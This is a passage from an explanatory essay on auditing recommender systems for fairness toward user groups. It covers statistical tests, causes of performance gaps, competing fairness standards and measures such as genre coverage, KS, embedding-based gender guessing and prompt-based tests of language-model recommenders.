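A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The F-statistic can test many groups at once, and it averages about 1 if the groups do not differ. For the three invented groups with 100 users each, F was 4.7. Chance alone would push it above about 3.0 only one time in twenty, so the differences are probably real. For GLM-4 on Last.fm, with the attributes in the prompt, F was 1.809 and the 5% threshold is about 1.5, so chance is again unlikely to explain all of the variation between the 29 groups. But chance alone would give an F of about 1, so more than half of that variation is noise. The range in the same run, 0.604, does not show how much of the variation is noise.

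A permutation test can check whether the range, the Gini index or any other disparity measure is larger than chance would explain. The researcher shuffles the group labels among the users, keeping the group sizes, and recalculates the disparity. If fewer than 50 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the disparity is significant at the 5% level. Because the shuffled groups are as small as the real ones, the test accounts for the inflation shown in the table.

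Testing every pair of groups separately can produce many false alarms. In the Last.fm test, about 20 of the 406 pairs would look significant at the 5% level even if the recommender served all groups equally. The Bonferroni correction, which Neophytou and colleagues used, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 406 pairs, that lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0001. The correction prevents most false alarms but also makes real gaps harder to detect.

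A confidence interval is more informative than a yes or no because it shows how large or small the true gap could plausibly be. Researchers often obtain one by bootstrapping. They randomly draw users from each group, with replacement, until each sample is as large as the original group, and then calculate the gap between the samples. They repeat this a thousand times or more and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. The interval would extend roughly 0.46 to either side of the measured gap for the groups of 279 and 2 users, and about 0.12 for groups of 279 and 31.

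To have an 80% chance of detecting a true NDCG gap of 0.05 at the 5% significance level, with a standard deviation of 0.33, an audit needs about 680 users in each group. The MovieLens test had 620 users in total. A non-significant gap in a test of that size is weak evidence that there is no true gap.

Bootstrapping users doesn't account for the random values that training often starts from, or for the split of the log, which may also be random. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz ran their experiment 50 times with different splits and starting values, comparing an older recommender, which finds items similar to those a user already liked, with a newer matrix factorisation model. The newer model's overall advantage was not stable from run to run, and in the first run it was not significant on their main metric (p = 0.071). Its effect on the gap between men and women was more robust. The older recommender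 served women noticeably worse than men, and the newer one closed most of that gap fairly consistently across the 50 runs.

The crudest remedy is to exclude groups below a minimum size. A standard error of at most 0.05 requires at least 44 users per group. The median group in the MovieLens test had 31, so this rule would remove more than half of the groups.

A multilevel model includes small groups but gives their data less weight. Mehrotra and colleagues used one for combinations of age, gender and topic. In its simplest form, such a model replaces each group's average with a weighted mix of that average and the overall average, and the group's own average gets more weight as the group grows. If true group scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05, the group's own average gets 86% of the weight for the group of 279 and 4% for the group of two. The low weight is appropriate because two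 people provide little evidence, but it also means that the model will hardly ever report that a tiny group is badly served.

The two people in the smallest group did get poor recommendations, and showing that requires no statistical test. A claim about how the recommender treats people like them does require one. Chance is less of a concern in very large audits. Most error bars in the Bing study were too small to see on the charts, so whether its gaps showed unfair treatment depended almost entirely on the other premises.

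### The recommender causes the gap

In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) measured gaps between user groups and looked for their causes. They tested collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from the choices of other users, on MovieLens-1M and two Last.fm logs, and compared average NDCG by gender and age. They found significant differences between women and men and between some age groups, but these did not always go in the same direction.

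A gap may come from the make-up of the training data. According to Ungruh (2025), about 28% of the users in MovieLens-1M are female and 4% are under 18, so a model trained on it may learn mostly what adult men like. *The Demographics of Cool*, a poster by Ekstrand and Pera (2017), reports that several recommendation methods were more accurate for the dominant groups, which raised the methods' overall scores without helping other users. But group size cannot be the whole explanation, since the better-served group in the 2018 study was not always the larger one. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues also suspect that popularity bias widens the gaps. Offline tests give higher scores to recommenders that suggest already popular items, and which items are popular depends on who the users are.

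They checked two explanations:

- **Profile size.** If men had simply rated more items than women, that could produce a gender gap even though the recommender treated equally active men and women alike. A linear model that took profile size into account did not explain the gaps.
- **Gender balance.** They resampled the training data so that women and men were equally represented, and then trained the recommenders again. The gaps became substantially smaller.

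The balance experiment is the stronger evidence because it measures the effect of changing the suspected cause, while a linear model can only adjust for differences already in the data. The experiment shows that the mix of training users contributed to the gap. Discarding men's data to balance the training set can narrow a gap by making men's recommendations worse, and Ekstrand, Das and colleagues recommend the technique only for diagnosis, not as a remedy.

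If controlling for usage removes a gap, the service may still have caused it. Neophytou and colleagues found that usage was the strongest predictor of NDCG, but they note that poor recommendations may be part of why some people use a service little. Suppose that in its first month a service pleases 60% of the men who join and 30% of the women. Those who are pleased go on to rate 200 films, and the others rate 20. Later, users with 200 ratings have an average NDCG of 0.40 and users with 20 ratings have 0.20, whatever their gender. Men then average 0.32 and women 0.26. Among people with the same number of ratings the gap is zero, so controlling for usage removes all of it, even though the service caused the gap in the first month.

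The objection is strongest when the control makes the gap disappear. In the 2018 study, the gap survived even a control that may remove too much. When the gap does disappear, researchers would need to follow people from the day they join to see whether the poor recommendations or the low usage came first. People who leave early are a further problem. The MIND benchmark, for instance, includes only people who clicked at least five articles in six weeks, so it leaves out a reader who gave up in the first week after one or two clicks.

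The age gap in the Bing audit shrank when the queries were matched, which suggests that younger users did worse because they asked harder questions. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues argue that this does not excuse the gap, because younger users still get worse answers and engineers now know which kinds of query to work on. They also warn that matching discards every query with no counterpart in the other group, so it hides any inequity that lies in those queries. Mehrotra and colleagues had the same worry, and asked on a slide for their talk whether they had controlled for too much.

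The causal premise is therefore too strict, because an operator may be responsible for a gap that its recommender inherited from elsewhere. Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, give the example of a music service that performs badly in one region because its data about that region's songs is poor. The algorithm is not at fault, but the company could pay for better data. Fairness depends on whether the operator could reduce the gap at a reasonable cost, and finding the cause is mainly useful for working that out.

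### The operator owes the groups equal scores

Suppose now that the gap is real, comparable, larger than chance, and within the operator's power to change. It is unfair only if the groups are entitled to something that one of them is not getting, and equal scores are not the only candidate. An operator might owe every group a guaranteed minimum, or the best service that it can achieve for that group. These standards can point in different directions:

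| | Older users | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG now | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Best NDCG that any known recommender achieves | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Shortfall | 0.02 | 0.15 |

If the standard is equal scores, older users have grounds for complaint because their score is 0.12 lower. If it is a minimum score of 0.30, neither group does. If it is the best score achievable for each group, younger users have grounds for complaint because their score, though higher, is much further below what it could be.

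Ekstrand and Pera argue against treating equality as the goal. In most settings users do not compete for good recommendations, since a good playlist for one listener takes nothing from another. They write that the inequality is a symptom of the actual problem, which is that the system fails some of its users. Training a model to minimise the difference between groups can narrow the gap by making the better-served group worse off, and they cite work in which the majority lost a good deal. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues consider it arguably unfair to lower the quality of one user's recommendations in the name of fairness. For example, a new user will get less accurate recommendations than a long-standing user for a while, and making the long-standing user's recommendations worse would not help the new one.

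The argument that good recommendations for one user take nothing from another is persuasive for finished lists, but less so for how companies build recommenders. A model has limited capacity to represent tastes, and a team has a limited number of engineers. If the model fits the majority's tastes first and the engineers work on whatever raises the overall average, the groups compete while the recommender is being built. The argument fails when items are scarce. If a job site gives men better recommendations than women, men may take posts that women would have applied for.

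*Parity in Markets* (2022) reports that even in markets where buyers compete for shares of scarce items, a parity requirement can leave the previously disadvantaged group with less than it had before.

A guaranteed minimum score for each group avoids levelling down, because lowering the better group's score does not help to meet it. The minimum is easy to check but hard to choose, since nobody has a principled way to say that an NDCG of 0.30 is enough. It also permits any inequality between groups that meet it. That is hard to accept for something like a search engine, which Mehrotra and colleagues compare to a public library.

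The standard of the best achievable score has a different weakness, because it accepts the data as given. The figure of 0.35 for older users may be low because their tastes are harder to predict, or because the catalogue, the log and every known model were made with younger users in mind. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues describe this as a choice between two assumptions in the research on algorithmic fairness. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect reality and different scores can be legitimate. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in any way that matters for the task, so a systematic difference in the data is itself a sign of discrimination. Only someone who accepts the second assumption will demand equal scores, and the scores can't show which assumption is correct.

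American law on hiring and housing treats a gap between groups as grounds for suspicion, not as proof of unlawful discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection procedure raises suspicion if the protected group's pass rate is below 80% of the other group's. The defendant can reply that the procedure serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less discriminatory method would serve it as well. The rule compares pass rates, so applying it to NDCG would be a stretch. It would be useless for AUC, because ratios of AUCs understate disparities.

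The last step carries over better than the threshold does. A gap is hardest to defend if an available recommender would serve the worse-off group better with little or no loss to the others. The experiment by Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz is an example. Women gained significantly from the switch to matrix factorisation (p = 0.013), and average recommendation quality for men did not fall, although men may have lost slightly in some of the repeated runs. Under any of the three standards, an operator who knew of that result and kept the older recommender would need a good reason.

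## Does an equal score show fair treatment?

A recommender may treat two groups differently even when their scores are equal. AUC, MRR and NDCG depend only on where a user's liked items are in the ranking, so they don't measure which other items are recommended. *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) compared the top ten films that four algorithms recommended to men and to women. For every algorithm, precision at 10 was similar for both genders, but romance films were recommended more often to women and action films more often to men.

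### Comparing genres

To measure such differences, Kheya and colleagues define category coverage, the average share of a user's recommendations that belongs to one category. A film with several genres counts partly towards each, so a romantic action film is half romance and half action. For a category c and a group of users:

coverage(c) = average over the group's users of [(1/k) × sum over the k recommended films of share(film, c)]

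Here share(film, c) is 1 divided by the film's number of genres if c is one of them, and 0 otherwise. The gender balance score adds up the differences between men and women:

gender balance score = sum over all categories of |coverage(c) for men − coverage(c) for women|

For each gender, the coverage of all genres adds up to 1. The score is therefore 0 when men and women get the same average mix of genres and 2 when their lists have no genre in common. Half the score is the share of list positions that would have to change genre for the two mixes to match. NeuMF, a neural recommender, scored 0.310 on MovieLens-1M with lists of 50 films, so about eight films per list would have to change genre. Kheya and colleagues also define versions of the score that give more weight to higher positions.

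They then retrained three recommenders with the score as a penalty. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, NeuMF's score fell from 0.172 to 0.033, while its NDCG fell only from 0.240 to 0.231. The penalty reduced NDCG more for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, where the score fell from 0.178 to 0.116 and NDCG from 0.152 to 0.116. These NDCG figures cover all users together, so they do not show whether women or men lost more.

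A low gender balance score can also come from a poor recommender. On MovieLens-1M, the nearest-neighbour method UserKNN had both the lowest gender balance score (0.020) and the lowest NDCG (0.018).

### When tastes differ

A more basic objection is that women and men may want different films. In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) report that women on MovieLens rated about 55 romance films and 52 action films on average, while men rated 37 and 83. They argue that a recommender should give groups the same predictions on average only if tastes are unrelated to the sensitive attribute. Otherwise, forcing the averages to match may make the recommendations much worse.

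Suppose a service has only action and romance films. Among men, 80% prefer action and 20% prefer romance, and the percentages are reversed for women. Everyone likes eight out of ten recommended films in their preferred genre and four out of ten in the other. The table compares three ways of filling a list of ten.

| How the service fills the lists | Precision, men | Precision, women | Gender balance score |
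|---|---|---|---|
| By gender: only action for men, only romance for women | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| By personal history: only the user's preferred genre | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| The same five action and five romance films for everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The precision gap is zero in every row, even though the lists based on gender give a fifth of each group mostly films they don't like. Those lists have the worst gender balance score of the three, but the identical lists get a perfect score despite having the lowest precision for both men and women.

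Kheya and colleagues accept that recommendations should respect preferences that differ by gender, but worry that a recommender which learns the typical pattern will exaggerate it. A man who watches mostly action films and some romance may stop getting romance films, and then his later history will contain none. They consider the stakes higher for news and jobs, and suggest giving fairness more weight there than in film recommendation. That emphasis seems right to me, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem, because the size of a gap in genres doesn't show whether it comes from taste or from a stereotype.

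### Independence from the sensitive attribute

The gender balance score is one way to check independence, which requires that recommendations, or the predicted scores behind them, do not depend on the sensitive attribute. Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, contrast independence with equity, which requires equally good recommendations. They measure independence with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares all the scores a model predicts for one group with all those it predicts for the other. KS is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the share of one group's scores at or below the threshold and the share of the other's. If 60% of the ratings predicted for men and 50% of those for women are at or below 3.5, and no other threshold gives a larger difference, KS is 0.10.

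KS ignores which item each score belongs to. Suppose a model predicts a rating of 4.5 for every romance film and 2.5 for every action film for women, and the reverse for men. If the catalogue has equally many films of each genre, half of each group's scores are 4.5 and half are 2.5. KS is then 0, although women's and men's lists share no films. KS can also be high when the lists are identical. If the model predicts ratings half a point lower for men on every film, the score distributions differ but the order of the films stays the same.

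Boratto and colleagues used KS and the NDCG gap to test methods for reducing unfairness to users. They found 15 such methods in recent conferences and journals, and could get working code for eight. They ran these on MovieLens-1M and on a Last.fm dataset of 268 listeners, and divided users into two gender groups and two age groups. The table shows some of the gender results on MovieLens, before and after applying the methods.

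| Recommender | Treatment | NDCG | NDCG gap, men minus women | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | balanced training data | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.035 → 0.030 | 0.007 → 0.007 |
| ItemKNN | balanced training data | 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.030 → 0.031 |
| PMF (matrix factorisation) | re-ranking of the lists | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.020 → 0.015 | 0.026 → 0.006 |
| SLIM-U | equal numbers of men and women among similar users | 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.032 → 0.115 |

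Recommending the most popular films to everyone comes close to perfect independence, and its KS ties for the lowest of the ten untreated recommenders. But its NDCG gap is the second largest. Most MovieLens users are men, so the most popular films are probably mostly ones that men like.

Boratto and colleagues conclude that only a few methods reduced unfairness substantially, and that these rarely reduced both the quality gap and KS. One method for rating prediction trains the model to make its predictions independent of gender. On MovieLens, two of its three variants lowered KS from 0.056 to 0.032 but widened the gap between women's and men's prediction errors from 0.029 to 0.046. For age groups, the same variants reduced both figures.

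The re-ranking method looks like the best exception, because it reduced both measures for gender with all four of its models on both datasets. However, KS was exactly 0.006 for all four models on MovieLens. Models this different are unlikely to agree so closely, so the figure probably reflects how the method scores its re-ranked lists. Re-ranking also widened the NDCG gap between age groups on Last.fm with all four models.

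The smaller group did not always get worse recommendations. Women made up 42% of the Last.fm listeners, but all ten untreated recommenders gave them a higher NDCG than men, and the difference was significant in seven. On MovieLens, all ten gave men a higher NDCG. Balancing the similar users in SLIM-U turned a lead of 0.128 for women on Last.fm into a lead of 0.072 for men. Some of that change may be chance, since there were only 268 listeners, but a method based on the assumption that the smaller group needs help can clearly overshoot.

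### Guessing a user's gender

A stricter way to check independence is to look inside the model. Most recommenders represent each user by a list of learned numbers, called an embedding. Wang and colleagues use the term process fairness for the requirement that a recommender use fair representations. In *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021) test whether a user's gender can be predicted from the embedding. They train a simple classifier on the embeddings and genders of 80% of the users, then use it to predict the gender of the other 20%.

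AUC here measures how well a classifier can guess a user's gender from the user's embedding. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random person of one gender above a random person of the other, so 0.5 is ideal and a high AUC is a bad sign. On MovieLens-1M, the AUC was 0.66 for matrix factorisation and 0.70 for a graph neural network, although both models had learned only from ratings. When the classifier used the average embedding of the films a user had rated instead of the user's own embedding, the AUC was still 0.62 and 0.68, so the films people rate also reveal something about their gender.

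Wu and colleagues' method, FairGo, passes the embeddings through a filter. A second network is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from a user's filtered embedding and those of the films the user rated. The filter is trained to make that prediction fail while keeping the predicted ratings accurate. After filtering, the AUC was 0.504 for both models, but the typical rating error (RMSE) for matrix factorisation rose from 0.868 to 0.915. An earlier filtering method reached an AUC of 0.518. With about 1,200 test users, the standard error is close to 0.02, so the test shows no clear difference between the two filters.

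A third method penalises the difference between the average ratings predicted for women and for men. It raised the AUC to 0.84, which should worry an auditor more than the other results. A recommender trained to equalise these averages can still encode gender more clearly than an untreated one. Wu and colleagues suspect this happens because the penalty does not remove information about gender from the embeddings.

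*Fairness-aware News Recommendation with Decomposed Adversarial Learning* applies the idea to the recommended articles instead of the embeddings.

The 2020 paper measures a list's unfairness by how accurately a classifier can predict the reader's gender from it. Its example is a reader who likes both fashion and basketball but gets only one of them because of their gender. The data contain 2,484 men and 1,744 women, so a classifier that always answered "man" would be right about 59% of the time. With NRMS, a standard neural news recommender, the classifier was right 63.9% of the time given only the top article and 69.2% given the top ten.

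Guessing tests have the same weakness as the gender balance score, because they count gender differences in taste as unfairness. In the film service above, the AUC for guessing gender from a user's list would be 1.0 for the lists based on gender, 0.8 for those based on personal history and 0.5 for the identical ones. The identical lists would again be rated the fairest, although people like them least.

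### Errors in predicted ratings

Yao and Huang avoid this problem by comparing the ratings that a model predicts for each group with the ratings that the group gave. If women rate an item higher than men do and the model predicts exactly that, the measures find nothing wrong. For each item, the error for a group is the average predicted rating minus the average actual rating. Four measures compare the errors of two groups and average the result over all items:

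- **Value unfairness** is the difference between the two errors, with their signs.
- **Absolute unfairness** is the difference between the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs.
- **Underestimation unfairness** is the difference in how far the predictions fall below the actual ratings, where a prediction that is too high counts as 0.
- **Overestimation unfairness** is the difference in how far the predictions exceed the actual ratings, where a prediction that is too low counts as 0.

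Yao and Huang's running example is course recommendation, so suppose that students rate two courses from 1 to 5:

| Course | Women: actual, predicted | Error | Men: actual, predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4.0, 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.6, 4.1 | +0.5 |
| Literature | 4.0, 4.2 | +0.2 | 3.2, 2.8 | −0.4 |

The four measures are then:

| Measure | Computer science | Literature | Average |
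|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Absolute | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Underestimation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Overestimation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

For computer science, the predictions are equally inaccurate for both genders, so absolute unfairness is zero. But the model would steer women away from a course that they like more than men do, and the other three measures capture this. The choice of measure depends on the harm. Underestimation matters most when missing a recommendation does serious harm, as when a talented student never hears of a subject, while overestimation matters most when people waste time on bad suggestions.

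By these formulas, value unfairness equals the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, and absolute unfairness is never greater than value unfairness. Absolute unfairness therefore cannot be high while value unfairness is low, although Yao and Huang, who defined the measures, suggest it can. All four measures also miss errors that cancel out within a group. If the model rates computer science one point too high for half of the women and one point too low for the other half, the women's average error is zero.

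Yao and Huang tested the measures on 400 simulated students whose tastes they knew. In the most unbalanced version, few women enjoyed science and technology, and the students' chances of having rated a course depended on their gender. A standard model had a value unfairness of 0.649 in this version. Penalizing value unfairness during training reduced it to 0.245 and also made the predictions more accurate. Penalizing the difference between the groups' average predictions instead raised it to 0.697, which supports their argument against requiring the same predictions for everyone. On MovieLens, value unfairness fell only from 0.234 to 0.223.

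In the simulation, Yao and Huang could check predictions for courses that a student had never rated. Real audits can't do this because their data contain no such ratings. If a site never showed computer science to the women who would have enjoyed it, none of the four measures can detect the error.

### Popular music

Another way to allow for taste is to compare a person's recommendations with their own listening history. Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, did this for 19,972 Last.fm users, of whom 4,415 were women. They defined a track's popularity as its total number of plays by all users. For each user, they compared the median popularity of tracks in the listening history with that of an equally long list of recommendations. The table gives the median change for each gender, next to NDCG@10.

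| Recommender | Change in popularity, women | Change in popularity, men | NDCG, women | NDCG, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks for everyone | +1,257% | +859% | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| VAE (neural network) | +793% | +716% | 0.171 | 0.197 |
| ALS (matrix factorisation) | +344% | +310% | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| SLIM | +87% | +104% | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| ItemKNN | +10% | +3% | 0.259 | 0.313 |
| BPR (matrix factorisation) | +4% | −6% | 0.118 | 0.132 |

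When everyone is recommended the most popular tracks, women and men have nearly the same NDCG, but the recommendations are much further from women's usual listening than from men's. Most of the other recommenders also push women further towards popular music than they push men. SLIM is the exception, but it has the largest NDCG gap, 0.062 in favour of men. SLIM would therefore be judged the least fair by NDCG alone, even though it treats women well on popularity.

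Some of the difference in popularity may come from the method. The women had listened to 101 tracks on average and the men to 153, and the recommendation lists were as long as the histories. A list of the 101 most popular tracks has a higher median popularity than a list of the top 153. The same effect could widen the gap for other recommenders that place popular tracks first.

### Adding a gender to the prompt

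A simple experiment can distinguish the film service that chose by gender from the one that chose by personal history. If a man and a woman have the same history, the first service gives them different lists and the second gives them the same list. Language-model recommenders make this easy to test, because a researcher can add the user's gender to a request and change nothing else.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a test of this type in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* In the neutral request, a fan of a named singer or film director asked for 20 titles. Other versions also described the fan by a trait such as gender, age, race or religion. The test covered 500 singers, 500 directors and eight sensitive attributes, with ChatGPT set to give reproducible answers. Comparing lists suits chatbots because they do not score every item, and a fixed candidate list would restrict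 what they can suggest.

The basic measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of titles two lists share by the number of distinct titles across both. Two lists of 20 with 15 titles in common have a Jaccard index of 15/25, or 0.6. Zhang and colleagues also use two measures that account for rank. For each trait, they average the similarity between its list and the neutral list, then compare the averages. The sensitive-to-neutral similarity range (SNSR) is the highest average minus the lowest. The sensitive-to-neutral similarity variance (SNSV) is, despite its name, the standard deviation of the averages. If the average similarity is 0.8 for men and 0.7 for women, SNSR is 0.10 and SNSV is 0.05.

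The reasoning is that the neutral list shows which group the model recommends for by default. If that list is closer to the one for men, women who don't mention their gender get recommendations meant for men. Zhang and colleagues found such differences in ChatGPT for several attributes. *FairEval* (2025) repeated the comparison with lists of 25 titles on two models from 2024 and added prompts that describe the user's personality. For films, ChatGPT 4o had an SNSR of 0.14 by race. For music, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an SNSV of 0.18 by religion.

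SNSR can be zero even when the stated trait affects the recommendations. Suppose every list has 20 titles, and the list for women shares ten with the neutral list while the list for men shares the other ten. Both have a Jaccard index of 0.33 with the neutral list, so SNSR is 0, even if the women's and men's lists have no title in common. Comparing those two lists directly would reveal the difference.

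*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (November 2026) makes that direct comparison and also separates the effect of stating a trait from differences in quality. It reports the hit-rate gap for prompts that mention no trait, and how much the lists change when the same prompts include one. The table shows results for a version of Llama 3 trained on MovieLens, the same model trained on data balanced by the attribute in question, and a version with extra training examples about the films' genres and plots.

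| Attribute | Training data | Hit-rate gap, percentage points | Jaccard index, neutral and stated trait | SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | standard | 0.45 | 0.831 | 0.052 |
| Gender | balanced by gender | 1.21 | 0.824 | 0.064 |
| Gender | extra film knowledge | 0.10 | 0.827 | 0.029 |
| Age | standard | 0.69 | 0.820 | 0.002 |
| Age | balanced by age | 0.38 | 0.831 | 0.008 |
| Age | extra film knowledge | 0.32 | 0.820 | 0.012 |

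For age, both changes to the training data narrowed the hit-rate gap but raised SNSR, so the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. However, the hit-rate gaps are weak evidence. With 1,375 women and 3,620 men in the test, the standard error of the gender gap is about one percentage point, as large as nearly every gap in the table.

The lists changed little when the prompt stated a trait. A Jaccard index of 0.83 between two lists of ten means that they share about nine titles. Rewording a neutral request without changing its meaning gave an average Jaccard index of 0.75 in a version of the model that differed only in how it wrote film titles. Rewording therefore changed the lists more than adding a gender did, and a researcher who skipped this check could mistake ordinary instability for a response to gender. A weak recommender can also look stable, since a model that largely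 ignores the user's history may ignore the user's gender too.

Even a clear change in the list is not necessarily unfair. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* treats such changes as signals to investigate rather than as evidence of discrimination. Someone who mentions their country when asking for songs may want songs from that country. *CFaiRLLM* (2024) therefore also considers how well the recommendations match users' true preferences, which helps separate a useful adjustment from a stereotype. Getting the same list with and without a stated gender is not necessarily fair either, because the model may already have inferred the gender from the films in the user's history.
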